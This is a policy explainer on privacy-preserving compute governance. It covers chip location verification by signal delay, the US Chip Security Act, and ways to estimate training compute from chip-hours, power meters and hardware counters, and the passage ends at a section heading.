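# Privacy-preserving and minimally invasive designs for compute governance

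## What compute governance is and why people object to it

Compute governance is the oversight of advanced AI through the chips and data centres that supply its processing power, or compute. Governments already do this in simple ways. The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China, and the European Union places extra duties on developers whose models take more than a set amount of compute to train. Researchers have proposed further measures, including international chip registers, hardware that reports how much work it has done, and controls that could halt a forbidden project. Critics object that such tools would let officials watch what people compute and would give a few governments or firms control over a resource that everyone increasingly needs. Designs meant to address these objections all aim to let an overseer check a particular fact about a computer while learning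 as little else as possible.

### Chips, clusters and how to count their work

An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor designed for the huge volume of parallel arithmetic that AI models require. Nvidia's H100, which cost about $34,000 at its release in 2022, is the usual unit of comparison. According to *What you need to know about AI chips*, by the research group Epoch AI, the five largest designers had shipped roughly 20 million AI chips by late 2025, about half of them Nvidia's. Developers connect thousands of these chips with fast links so that they can all work on one task, forming a cluster that is usually in a single data centre. Epoch AI estimates in *What you need to know about AI data centers* that xAI trained its Grok 4 model on the equivalent of about 100,000 H100s.

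Clusters are used for both training and inference. In training, a developer runs vast amounts of data through a model and adjusts its weights, the numbers that store what it has learned. Inference is running the finished model to answer requests. Each answer takes far less compute than training, but the total across all answers is large. OpenAI used about half of its 2025 compute for research and training and about half for inference, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). The word "training" is also used loosely, since the run that produces the named model is only the last step. Denain and Wu (2026) point out in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that this run follows a long series of experiments, synthetic data generation and models that the company never releases.

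Most proposals nevertheless focus on training. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) explain why in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. A copy of a finished model can run on little hardware, and people can steal its weights or share them. An overseer is then unlikely to find every copy, whereas the original training run needed a large, conspicuous computer.

The unit of training compute is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as a single addition or multiplication. FLOP/s is a rate, the number of such operations per second. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the documentation for a database of AI models, sets out two ways to work out a total when the developer has not published one. One starts from the hardware:

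training compute = number of chips × seconds of use × peak FLOP/s per chip × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of its peak speed that a chip reaches in practice, typically 30 to 50 per cent in a large training run. OpenAI's ImageGPT took about 2,500 chip-days to train on Nvidia's V100, which peaks at 125 trillion FLOP/s. At 30 per cent utilisation, that is 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP. At the same utilisation, 100,000 H100s, each with a peak of about 990 trillion FLOP/s, would need about 39 days to perform 10²⁶ FLOP. Epoch AI lists Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, as the largest known run.

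The other method starts from the model:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training examples × epochs

Parameters are, roughly, the weights, and an epoch is one pass through the data. The six is the sum of about two operations per parameter to produce an output and about four to work out how to correct it. The two methods should agree, but they require very different disclosures. Data-centre operators already record chip counts and hours for billing, while leading developers closely guard model size and the quantity of training data. So an overseer who needs only the total can, at least in principle, get it without asking about the model.

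### Why compute is a practical point of oversight

The usual case for compute governance is that compute is easier to control than the other ingredients of AI, data and algorithms. Those are information, which is easy to copy. The US government tried in the 1970s to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm and failed. Sastry and colleagues argue that compute is different because it is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and because very few companies can make it.

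Compute is detectable mostly because AI data centres are large. OpenAI's Stargate data centre in Abilene, Texas, will need about as much electricity as the city of Seattle, and satellites can pick out the rows of cooling equipment around its buildings. Compute is excludable because chips are physical objects, so whoever holds one can disconnect everybody else, and two users cannot have the same processing time. It is also quantifiable, because an inspector can count chips and look up their speeds. One company, TSMC, fabricates nearly all leading-edge AI chips, mainly in Taiwan. It depends on lithography machines that only ASML of the Netherlands makes, and on fast memory that comes mostly from three suppliers.

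The concentrated supply chain does not give an overseer complete control. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through the end of 2025. The middle estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of the country's total compute. Huawei, which US export controls cut off from TSMC, has its chips made through a separate manufacturing chain and accounted for roughly 6 per cent of AI chips in 2025. An overseer's restrictions also give others a reason to escape the supply chain that the overseer relies on.

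No one now checks everything an inspector could count. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) reviewed the European Union, the United States and the United Kingdom and found no independent technical means of verifying a developer's compute figures in any of them. For now, laws that set compute thresholds rely on developers to report their own figures accurately.

Closing that gap requires two parties. The prover, which might be an AI company, a data-centre operator or a state, must show that it is following a rule. The verifier, which might be a regulator, a rival state or an international body, checks that it is. The workload is whatever the chips are computing, meaning the code, the data and the model. A verifier that could read the entire workload could easily check a rule about it, but the prover has strong reasons to refuse that access. The privacy problem in compute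 governance is largely about what the verifier can accept instead.

### Insurance value

Part of the interest in these systems is in preparing for strict limits on AI that nobody has yet imposed. Their insurance value is the benefit of having oversight ready if such limits prove necessary, weighed against the loss if they do not. Let *p* be the probability that the limits prove necessary, *B* the advantage in that case of having oversight in place over improvising it, and *C* the loss from having built it for nothing. Building ahead is worthwhile if *p* × *B* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *C*. If *p* is one in ten, *B* must be more than nine times *C*. *C* includes the chance that someone abuses a standing system, as well as the money spent. Abuse can also reduce *B*, because a government may misuse its powers in a real emergency. People disagree about all three quantities. Having this option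 ready has prominent backers. Anthropic said in June 2026 that the world should be able to slow or pause frontier development, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*. In July, 1,324 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support work on the tools to do so, in a letter excerpted by Willison (2026), a programmer who chronicles the field.

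### Four objections

**Exposure of secrets.** Almost everything people do now leaves some trace in a computer, so records of computation can reveal people's private lives. Sastry and colleagues name the policy analyst Adam Thierer and the AI researcher Jeremy Howard, both writing in 2023, as critics who see compute governance as a danger to privacy and civil liberties. For instance, if cloud companies had to report their customers' usage, officials could learn which firms or individuals are working on what.

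For frontier AI, the more pressing worry is commercial confidentiality. OpenAI published far more about how it built GPT-2 than about how it built GPT-4. It did not disclose GPT-4's training compute, and outside estimates rely on second-hand reports. A mandatory report would put that figure in a government file. If it leaked, competitors and foreign governments would know roughly how much they had to spend to match the model. Some laboratories let only a select group of employees see such details, so each new recipient adds to the risk of a leak. Ordinary consumers do not rent clusters, so they have much less to lose from a rule about clusters, as long as it is not extended beyond them.

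**Concentration of power.** Whoever can decide which large computations go ahead has power over much besides safety. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, a 2025 proposal for hardware that could verify or enforce international rules on AI chips, itself acknowledges that a global regime would have "significant potential for abuse". It warns that the governments in control could use the system to serve their own interests. If chips needed a regular licence to keep running, and only one state issued the licences, that state could shut down a rival's hospitals and laboratories in a trade dispute.

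Howard objects to the concentration of power in companies as well as in states. In a June 2026 comment that Willison (2026) reproduced, he attacked Anthropic for using its best model on frontier research while denying others the same use, warned of a "dangerous power imbalance", and said he would rather open AI up than slow it down. He was talking about laboratories, not rules for chips, but the reasoning carries over, because a licensing system that only the largest firms can satisfy would protect them from competitors. But compute is already concentrated, and leaving it ungoverned does not spread it out. By Epoch AI's count, five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Oversight could add a legal power of command on top of ownership, and it matters a great deal who holds that power.

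Another objection is that a mechanism that lets an authority disable a chip also creates a weakness that attackers could exploit. Nvidia is the most prominent holder of this view. In *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber Jr., calls built-in off switches "a gift to hackers and hostile actors" and points out that the company's processors are used in medical scanners, air-traffic radar and city traffic systems. His historical example is the Clipper Chip, which the US National Security Agency introduced in 1993. It offered strong encryption but gave the government access through keys held in escrow. Researchers found fundamental flaws in it, and the mere existence of the government's access undermined users' confidence.

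Nvidia sells the chips and would rather sell them without restrictions, so it has a stake in the argument. Its engineering objection still holds, and Sastry and colleagues, who favour compute governance, also say that remote off switches can introduce security risks and that a central store of compute records would attract thieves. But the objection applies to some designs more than others. Reber does not object to diagnostic and monitoring software that customers run with their knowledge and consent. A chip that responds to a query when its owner allows it is much closer to that software than to a Clipper Chip.

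People worry that a limited system may expand beyond its original purpose once the hardware is in place and the institution that runs it has staff and a budget. One example is the US Chip Security Act, a bill that a bipartisan group introduced in May 2025, which would require chipmakers to include tracking technology that can identify illegally exported chips. The news report quoted in Slashdot's *Nvidia Rejects US Demand For Backdoors in AI Chips* says the bill leaves open the possibility of further measures, including remote kill switches. Leaving that possibility open does not grant the power to install them, but a company deciding whether to accept location tracking still has to consider what a later bill might require.

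Compute controls can also expand without any new law. Sastry and colleagues describe a sceptic who expects identity checks on cloud customers to cover a sizeable part of the industry as compute use grows, even if the threshold is high today. The growth in training compute for frontier language models, about fivefold a year since 2020, supports this prediction. At that rate, a threshold set at the size of the largest run would, two years later, catch runs one twenty-fifth the size of the new largest.

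### The guardrails of 2024

Sastry and colleagues list most of these dangers together, along with remedies that are the natural starting point for the design work. Besides threats to privacy, leaks of strategic and commercial information, economic costs and the centralisation of power, they give several reasons compute governance may not work. Better algorithms and cheaper chips reduce the compute needed for a given capability. Some specialised models need little compute. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took less than 10²³ operations, about a hundredth of what models like GPT-4 took. People who lose access to chips also smuggle them, rent them abroad or build their own supply.

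These failures matter to the civil-liberties objections because a regulator who sees dangerous models fall below the threshold will feel pressure to lower it, and a lower threshold affects more people. Sastry and colleagues recommend that governments rely on other tools at that point. This is sound advice, but nothing in the hardware would force a government to follow it.

Their five guardrails are these:

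1. *Leave out small-scale AI compute and all non-AI compute.* Data-centre AI chips made up less than 1 per cent of high-end chips in 2022, and roughly one in 400,000 of all chips. In early 2024, renting enough of them to perform 10²⁶ operations would have cost at least $100 million, far beyond any individual or university laboratory.
2. *Use privacy-preserving practices and technologies.* Identity checks could apply only to direct buyers of very large amounts of cloud compute and draw on chip-hours and chip types, which providers already record. In time, hardware might send a regulator a single bit: compliant or not. Nuclear inspectors have a precedent in "information barriers", devices that confirm a fact about a warhead without revealing its design.
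3. *Reserve compute controls for harms that justify prevention.* Fines and lawsuits after the event suit most harms. They do not suit a catastrophe so large that nobody could pay for it.
4. *Revisit the controlled technologies and thresholds often*, at least once a year, since a rule can become too strict as easily as too loose.
5. *Attach substantive and procedural safeguards*, in statute where possible. These include limits on what a regulator may ask for, judicial review, protection for whistleblowers, inspectors general and public reports.

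The five guardrails address some objections better than others. They address secrecy most fully. Their response to concentration of power is domestic legal checks, which offer little reassurance to a foreign state subject to another country's licences. They include information security, but none of them explains how to keep an attacker away from an off switch. Four of the five are promises about conduct, which a later government can break without touching the chips. Only the privacy technologies could build the restraint into the hardware. Heim, Anderljung and colleagues acknowledge in their own summary, *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, that several of the nineteen co-authors worked at OpenAI and that many of the mechanisms had received only cursory study.

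### Four tests for a design

The objections and the gaps in the guardrails suggest four questions to put to any proposed design.

How much a compute governance design exposes depends partly on what the verifier learns and who else could learn it. A yes-or-no answer about total compute reveals much less than a list of customers. Where the records are kept also matters, because a log in the prover's own building exposes less than a copy in a ministry.

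Designs differ in which later measures they could support, and the features that make a chip valuable as insurance often also make it open to abuse. A chip that stops working without a fresh licence would greatly help a government that needs to halt a training run, but it is also much more dangerous than a chip that can prove only its rough location, which would be of little help.

Chip-based verification requires trusting whoever designs the chip, holds the keys and interprets the answer. If all three are in one country, a verifier elsewhere has to take that country's word for the answer, and a prover who fears a hidden function in the chip has to take its word that there is none.

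Compute governance systems differ in how easily someone can expand them. If the controlling party can expand a system with a software update, users may get no warning. If expansion requires new chips, a new legislative vote or the agreement of several rival states, opponents have time to notice and a chance to block it.

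## Checking where chips are from signal delay

The least invasive of the proposed designs checks only where a chip is. US officials want this information because they lose track of chips after export. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, points out in AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, has no reliable way to tell where a chip ends up after its first sale. Smugglers often buy chips through shell companies in countries that the controls do not cover, then move them on. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate committee in December 2026 that he believed computers containing his company's chips had been smuggled, according to *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026).

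The leading proposal is to measure how long a chip takes to answer a message. Network researchers have located ordinary computers this way since at least 2004. The version for AI chips, usually called ping-based or delay-based location verification, adds a signature so that the verifier knows which chip answered.

### From delay to distance

The check needs a chip that holds a secret signing key and a server, called a landmark, whose position the verifier already knows. It has four steps:

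1. The landmark sends the chip a fresh random number and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs the number with its key and returns it.
3. The landmark stops the clock and checks the signature against a list of genuine chips.
4. The verifier converts the elapsed time into the greatest distance at which the chip could be.

Because the number is random, nobody can prepare the answer in advance. The signature stops a computer closer to the landmark from answering in the chip's place.

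The last step rests on the speed of light. In glass fibre a signal covers about 200,000 km per second, and the message has to travel both ways, so

distance ≤ signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

If the answer comes back after 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 200,000 km/s × 0.010 s ÷ 2 = 1,000 km away. Each further millisecond adds 100 km to this limit, even if the delay comes from indirect cable routes, queues at routers, or the time the chip takes to compute the signature. A chip across the street from the landmark could take 10 milliseconds to answer on a congested line, and the verifier would learn only that it was within 1,000 km.

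A quick answer is therefore stronger evidence of a chip's location than a slow one. Suppose an exporter has a licence to ship chips to Singapore. Hainan, the nearest part of China where anyone is likely to build a large data centre, is about 1,900 km away, so a chip there cannot answer a Singapore landmark in less than 19 milliseconds. A chip in Singapore should answer within a few milliseconds. Ruling out China is harder from Hanoi, because the Chinese border is only about 140 km away and the answer would have to arrive within 1.4 milliseconds.

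To enforce an export rule, officials need to establish only that a chip is outside the forbidden countries. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), treats this as a separate and easier problem than finding a chip that could be anywhere. IAPS considers the easier check worth adding to chips as soon as possible, while finding a chip anywhere still involves several unsolved problems.

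Each additional landmark can narrow the region, because it adds a circle to the map and the chip must be where all the circles overlap. For example, suppose two landmarks are 1,500 km apart and measure round trips of 10 and 8 milliseconds. Their circles have radii of 1,000 and 800 km, and they overlap in a lens-shaped area 300 km across at its widest and nearly 1,000 km from tip to tip. A third landmark off to one side can shorten that area. The verifier has to build or rent secure servers in enough places, including countries where smuggling is common and a trustworthy host may be hard to find.

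A verifier can also shrink the circles by assuming that signals travel at realistic speeds instead of the physical maximum. *AI Compute Governance Verifying AI Chip Location* gives an example with a delay of 0.03 milliseconds per kilometre, six times what light in fibre needs. A 6-millisecond round trip then puts the chip within 100 km, instead of the 600 km allowed by the speed of light in fibre. But this precision depends on a guess about the network. IAPS warns that an operator with dark fibre, a private line free of other people's traffic, could answer faster than the verifier expects and make a distant chip seem close. Using the full speed of light in fibre removes most of that risk. A very cautious verifier would also allow for radio links, whose signals travel at nearly 300,000 km per second. The limit for a 10-millisecond round trip would then be 1,500 km.

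### Why not use GPS?

GPS would be far more precise than signal delay. IAPS puts its accuracy at roughly 3 to 100 metres, against 10 to 1,000 km for delay-based methods. Phone masts and Wi-Fi routers can place a device within 50 to 500 metres in a city. But a GPS receiver calculates and reports its own position, and its owner may want to deceive the verifier. Equipment costing about $200 can feed it false signals. Satellite reception is also poor inside many data centres, and using masts or routers would typically require an antenna on the chip.

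An operator can delay a chip's reply, which makes the chip seem farther away, but cannot make the reply arrive sooner than light could carry it. Delay enlarges the circle in which the chip could be, and that circle still contains the true location. So a smuggler in China cannot use delay to make a chip appear to be in Singapore. IAPS expects moderately and highly capable adversaries to find ways of manipulating the method, but thinks a central register of chips would make large-scale deception impractical for most non-state groups.

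### What the verifier learns

A successful check gives the verifier the chip's identity, its rough location and the time of the answer. The signed reply contains a random number, but no code, data, model weights or anything else from the workload. It does not show whether the chip is training a model or idle. IAPS stresses that the method would not permit "invasive, unilateral monitoring", because the owner uses it to support a claim about where the chips are.

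A register of checks on every chip would reveal more than a single check on one chip. It would show how many chips a company has in each region and when it moves them. Competitors would like to know this, and a state might regard the position of a military cluster as secret. IAPS suggests that regulators could use location data to detect large concentrations of chips and roughly estimate the size of model someone was training there. Its example is the 2023 US reporting requirement for clusters with a theoretical peak of 10²⁰ FLOP/s. Officials who used the data this way would be doing more than checking export licences, though they still could not see what the chips were computing.

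The check could reveal less about individual chips if it used group signatures, which prove that some member of a group signed a message without showing which one. If every chip in a shipment to Malaysia held a signing key for the same group, a landmark could confirm that 1,000 genuine chips from the shipment had answered from nearby without telling them apart. The scheme would have to stop one chip from answering for missing ones. Each chip could attach a pseudonym that stays the same for one round of checks and changes for the next, so that the verifier could spot duplicates but nobody could track a chip between rounds. If three chips failed to answer, the verifier would know only the number and would have to ask the owner which ones they were.

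Even when the signature hides which chip replied, the internet address on the reply often points to a particular data centre. Sending the reply through a relay hides the address but adds delay, which makes the chip's location less certain.

Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* describes a variant in which systems confirm that they are still together rather than where they are. This could show that nobody had removed part of a cluster for resale, but it would not detect the owner moving the whole cluster. It therefore suits a regulator who has already inspected the site once.

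### What it would cost and how well it would work

IAPS estimated that a software-only system would probably cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years, since the chips would need no new hardware. Kellerman reports in *This Chip will Self-Destruct* that a start-up has since tried the basic method on an Nvidia H100. The company programmed the chip to ping Google data centres around the world and used the response times to locate it to within 500 km. That is precise enough to show that a chip in Singapore is not in China, but not to show the same for a chip in Hanoi, which is much closer to the Chinese border. The chip's owner was also cooperating, so the test is evidence that existing chips can do the timing, but little evidence of how well the system would work against a smuggler.

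The most thorough assessment is *Tracking AI Chips*, which Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology published in September 2026. They judged the possible methods by whether an outsider could verify the result, how accurate and secure the method was, and whether officials could repeat the check. They rated pings and physical inspections above other geolocation methods, inventory software, and inspections by video or mail. Pings cost less than inspections and become relatively cheaper as the number of chips grows. They therefore recommend a central ping system, with inspectors following up anything suspicious.

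CSET is much less enthusiastic about the results than IAPS was. It concludes that the government could deploy location verification at a "feasible but non-trivial cost", and that this would produce leads for investigators and make smuggling more expensive. But the three researchers also find "significant shortcomings", which they think policymakers have given too little attention. They put the accuracy at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). The two cost estimates are closer than they look, because IAPS priced the software and servers for a first system, whereas CSET has in mind a permanent one that includes inspectors and tracks where every exported chip is supposed to be, even after several changes of owner.

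That record is the most sensitive part of the design, so who keeps it matters as much as the timing method. CSET recommends making a single body responsible for knowing each chip's intended location and reporting any chip found elsewhere. This could be BIS, the chip designers or a trusted third party. For the landmarks and the servers that collect the reports, CSET recommends a third party certified by BIS, to avoid conflicts of interest. Nvidia, for example, would be looking for evidence against its own customers if it ran the system. If BIS ran it, a US agency would hold a record of where AI chips are all over the world.

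A certified third party is a reasonable compromise for a US export rule. It could report only the chips that fail the check and keep the locations of the rest private. But a buyer abroad would still be relying on an organisation that answers to the US government, and Chinese officials already suspect tracked chips of having hidden functions. *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (Schneier, 2025) notes that they summoned Nvidia in 2025 over alleged location tracking and remote shutdown. The operator's records would also be a prime target for spies.

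### Silent chips and stolen keys

Keeping chips offline is simpler for smugglers than faking a location. The verifier then knows only that some chips have stopped responding. They may be in Shenzhen, broken, in storage or behind a badly configured firewall. IAPS suggests treating a lack of response as a reason to investigate, which is why CSET's leads need inspectors to follow them up. A list of unresponsive chips will do little good if BIS has too few people to visit the sites, and Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes the agency's resources as extremely constrained.

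Some lawful owners also keep their chips off the internet, usually for security. The CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports a legal requirement for location checks, proposes on-site audits for these air-gapped data centres. An auditor can count chips and read serial numbers without inspecting the workload, but the audits would still require the owners with the strongest reasons for secrecy to let an outsider into the building.

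Stolen keys are a more serious technical problem. The landmark identifies a chip by its key, so if someone with physical access extracted the key and copied it to another computer, that computer could answer from an approved country, with genuine timing, while the chip worked elsewhere. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, propose identifying chips by small physical differences in the hardware, which are harder to copy than a key. Their prototype re-identified chips with up to 100 per cent accuracy, but only in small-scale tests. A real system would have to distinguish hundreds of thousands of chips of the same model as they aged and ran at different temperatures.

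Even a flawless location check would not identify who is using a chip. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a chip in Singapore that might be serving an American company's regional customers or might be part of a cluster controlled by an intermediary with links to China. The chip would pass the check in either case. Officials need different rules for remote access, and those rules could require cloud companies to disclose much more about their customers than a ping reveals.

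### The Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, introduced the Chip Security Act in 2025. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, the original version would require high-performance AI chips to have "chip security mechanisms" before export, which could include periodic check-ins with a server, export certificates or software that authenticates the chip. Exporters would have to report credible evidence that someone had diverted or tampered with their products.

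The revised Chip Security Act that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 allows a wider range of measures than the phrase "chip tracking" suggests. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes its definition of a security mechanism, which covers software, firmware, hardware and physical measures. Pings and periodic audits at the buyer's site would both count. The Commerce Department would choose among the options and have up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement, using techniques that were "feasible and appropriate" at that date. This is close to CSET's advice that regulators begin with a flexible rule, let industry test several methods and only then decide whether to mandate one.

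Rehman, a blogger who admits to having no legal experience, sensibly objects to the wording on audits, because a "periodic" visit need not be a surprise, and an owner who knows the date can move chips in or out beforehand. Nuclear inspectors use short-notice visits for this reason. Rehman also thinks the deadlines are far too long. However, the one-year limit for the main requirement matches what Avellar considers practical. Avellar's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* selects methods that officials could put in place in about a year.

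The bill addresses the fear of off switches with a clause, quoted by the CAIS Action Fund, that bars the government from using the act to require a kill switch or geofencing (a function that stops a chip from working outside a permitted area). The group also emphasises that companies, not the government, would receive the location data, and that agencies would have no live feed. Companies would notify the authorities only if they had credible evidence of diversion or tampering. The group rejects the comparison with the Clipper Chip, arguing that a location check gives nobody a key to the owner's communications.

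The CAIS Action Fund is right on that point. An attacker who stole the landmark's records could not use them to read or stop anyone's work. The clause on kill switches also offers real protection, though it is legal rather than technical. IAPS describes a further step regulators could take once chips can prove their location, a "region lock" that could disable any chip that failed the check or slow its links to other chips. The act would not allow officials to demand such a lock, but a later Congress could change that.

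The arrangement for the data is harder to defend. It protects customers from the government by leaving their records with companies that already know who they are, but it also relies on those companies to find wrongdoing among their own buyers. That conflict of interest led CSET to recommend an independent operator, which would probably catch more smugglers but would be one more organisation holding the records.

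Industry's main criticism of the bill is that it is impractical. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the bill's tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and one of its sponsors, told *MIT Technology Review* that Nvidia representatives had reacted to the technical requirements with "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026). The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when the magazine asked it to confirm the story.

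Foster wants the bill to pass, so his recollection alone would not settle much, but Nvidia's conduct supports him. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that Nvidia announced at the end of November that it would require cloud providers outside the United States that specialise in renting out AI chips to use its monitoring software, Fleet Intelligence, to help combat smuggling. This announcement and the H100 demonstration make it hard to maintain that chips cannot report a rough location. However, the association's word "untested" is accurate for whether the reports would hold up against a smuggler with money and physical access to the chips.

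Mark Dalton argues in the R Street Institute's *The Export Control Cascade Part 2* that the act would create a new attack surface, giving intruders more places to break in. He also argues that its supporters have cut short the debate by trying to attach it to the National Defense Authorization Act, the defence bill that Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. This second complaint has some force, because the choice between pings and audits, and who keeps the records, would affect owners more than the general principle that exporters should know where their chips are.

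In July 2026, Beijing protested against lawmakers' plan to add three measures aimed at China to the defence bill, according to *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026). By early December, the leaders of both chambers had agreed to add them. The last approval they needed was from Senator Tim Scott, who gave it on 3 December, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). Senator Elizabeth Warren, who backs all three measures, said that exported chips should be "tagged so we can tell what country it goes to". Signal delay can locate chips at about that level of detail.

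The Chip Security Act was not yet law on 9 December 2026. Two days earlier, IANS's *Republican Senator says US must pass chip export-control law now* (2026) reported that Senator Jim Banks was urging the Senate to pass the defence bill and had called Cotton's export-control legislation "baked into" it. House Republicans then published a text dated 8 December. *В США ужесточат ограничения на экспорт чипов в Китай* (2026), a report on that text by the Russian state news agency RIA Novosti, covers new limits on chip exports to China but does not mention location checks. If Congress enacts the committee's version before the end of the year, the Commerce Department will have until late 2027 to decide what exporters must install.

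## Measuring total compute without seeing the work

Proof that a chip is in Singapore doesn't show whether it is training a frontier model, answering customers' questions or sitting idle. Rules that apply above a certain amount of compute therefore also require measuring how much work the chips have done. A verifier can roughly estimate this from chip-hours, electricity meters and counters inside the chips, without reading any code, data or weights. But each kind of evidence reveals something about the prover, and the prover can falsify some of the evidence.

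### From chip-hours to a limit

The hardware formula for estimating a model's training compute (chips × peak FLOP/s per chip × utilisation × seconds) also lets a verifier calculate an upper limit on the computation a cluster could have done. At 40 per cent utilisation, 30,000 chips with a peak of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s each, roughly the speed of an H100, perform 1.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s and need about 96 days to reach 10²⁶ FLOP. A verifier who wants a guarantee can assume 100 per cent utilisation, which nobody achieves in practice, and the cluster would still need 39 days. If a company rented it for only 30 days, no run of that size took place there, and the verifier has no reason to ask anything else. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, call this upper limit a theoretical compute budget. It caps the size of any single job, even if only the customer knows what the jobs were.

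Once the compute budget is large enough for a forbidden run, the verifier needs to know how the compute was used. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes compute accounting, in which the prover declares its workloads and the verifier checks that they add up to nearly all the available compute. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) suggests that the declarations could be receipts that prove a job's size without revealing its content.

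Suppose the 30,000 chips ran for the full 96 days, or 69 million chip-hours, and the company declares one training run of 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. At 40 per cent utilisation, that run would use about 35 million chip-hours. The company has to account for the other 34 million, which would be almost enough for a second run of the same size.

The weak point is utilisation, which Baker and colleagues put at below 1 per cent to around 90 per cent, depending on the workload, the hardware and the engineers' skill. If the company achieved only 20 per cent, its honest run would have filled all 69 million hours, and half of them would look suspicious. But if the verifier accepted a claim of 20 per cent, a company that really achieved 40 could hide a second run in the hours it saved. Baker and colleagues propose that the verifier assume an efficient operator and, if necessary, help honest ones to become efficient.

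Repeated work causes a similar problem. Training software often discards intermediate results to save memory and computes them again later. As a rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter for each token, and two of those produce the output. Repeating those two can increase the total by as much as a third. A model that needs 10²⁵ FLOP by this calculation could therefore use 1.33 × 10²⁵ on the chips, and a verifier who measures the hardware has to decide whether the difference is repetition or another job.

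### Chip registries and cloud records

A registry supplies the first number in the formula. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes that monitors count AI chips as they leave the factory and track them to their final owners. Fewer than two dozen factories could make suitable chips at the time. The registry would list each chip's identity number and its owner's name. Owners would report sales and breakages, and inspectors would check random entries. From the registry alone, a verifier would know that an owner of 30,000 H100s could not have performed more than about 9.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in a year.

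Like a register of location checks, the directory would expose the size of every owner's fleet. It would also miss smuggled chips and untraceable chips sold before the counting began, so it would limit only the compute that the verifier knows about.

Cloud companies hold much better evidence of use, because they charge by the hour and by the type of chip. Heim, Fist and colleagues judge that customers would find it very difficult or impossible to alter these billing records. Names, payment cards and internet addresses are easier to fake. If one customer can open ten accounts, the total for each account doesn't show how much that customer uses, so the records are useful only with identity checks, known in banking as "know your customer". For the largest customers, these checks could include finding out who ultimately owns the company.

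Identity checks expose more than bills do because they connect named people to their computing. Providers may also hold a customer's location, device type, language and browsing cookies. A rule the US Commerce Department proposed in early 2024 would have made American cloud companies verify all their foreign customers, including those who rented very little, and critics objected on privacy grounds. A narrower scheme, which Ansari attributes to Egan and Heim, would have providers count each customer's chip-hours and raise a warning at set fractions of a threshold. The provider would not need to look at the customer's code, but it would need to track the rate of computing as well as the total, since a customer can move a half-finished run from one provider to another.

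Ansari points out that cloud providers' billing records do not cover clusters that companies run for themselves and do not combine usage across providers. Google trains its own models on its own chips, so if a regulator relied on cloud records there, the company being checked would be keeping the evidence.

### Power meters and chip counters

An electricity meter can show when chips are busy without relying on the operator's software. Training uses a lot of power for a long time. Training BLOOM, a large language model from 2022, used about 3,600 kWh a day, according to Ansari. Baker and colleagues suggest putting meters on the units that supply power to each server, along with seals and cameras to reveal tampering. Inspectors could read the meters on site under the owner's supervision, and the owner could open a random sample of the meters to look for hidden functions.

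Turning electricity into FLOP is harder:

total FLOP = energy used in joules × FLOP per joule

The second term depends on the precision of the arithmetic, how much data the chip moves to and from memory, and the chip's clock speed and temperature. Meta noticed that the speed of its Llama 3 training run varied by 1 to 2 per cent with the time of day. A few ordinary meters can measure a whole data centre's power use, but the verifier has to subtract the power used for cooling and networking. Metering every chip avoids the subtraction but may require new parts in thousands of servers.

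Counters inside the chip measure the work more directly. Ansari notes that the H100 already counts floating-point operations, instructions, memory accesses and traffic to other chips. But engineers designed these counters for debugging, and the operator's software reads them. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) explain in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* that an operator could invent the readings, or replay those from a permitted job while running a forbidden one. The counters are therefore fairly good evidence for a cloud company checking a customer who cannot touch the hardware, but poor evidence for a government checking the owner. Ansari judges that a meter able to resist tampering by the owner still needs research and development.

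A daily power reading or operation count reveals little beyond how busy the cluster was. More frequent readings reveal more about the work, so they are useful both for identifying training and for spying.

### Telling training from other work

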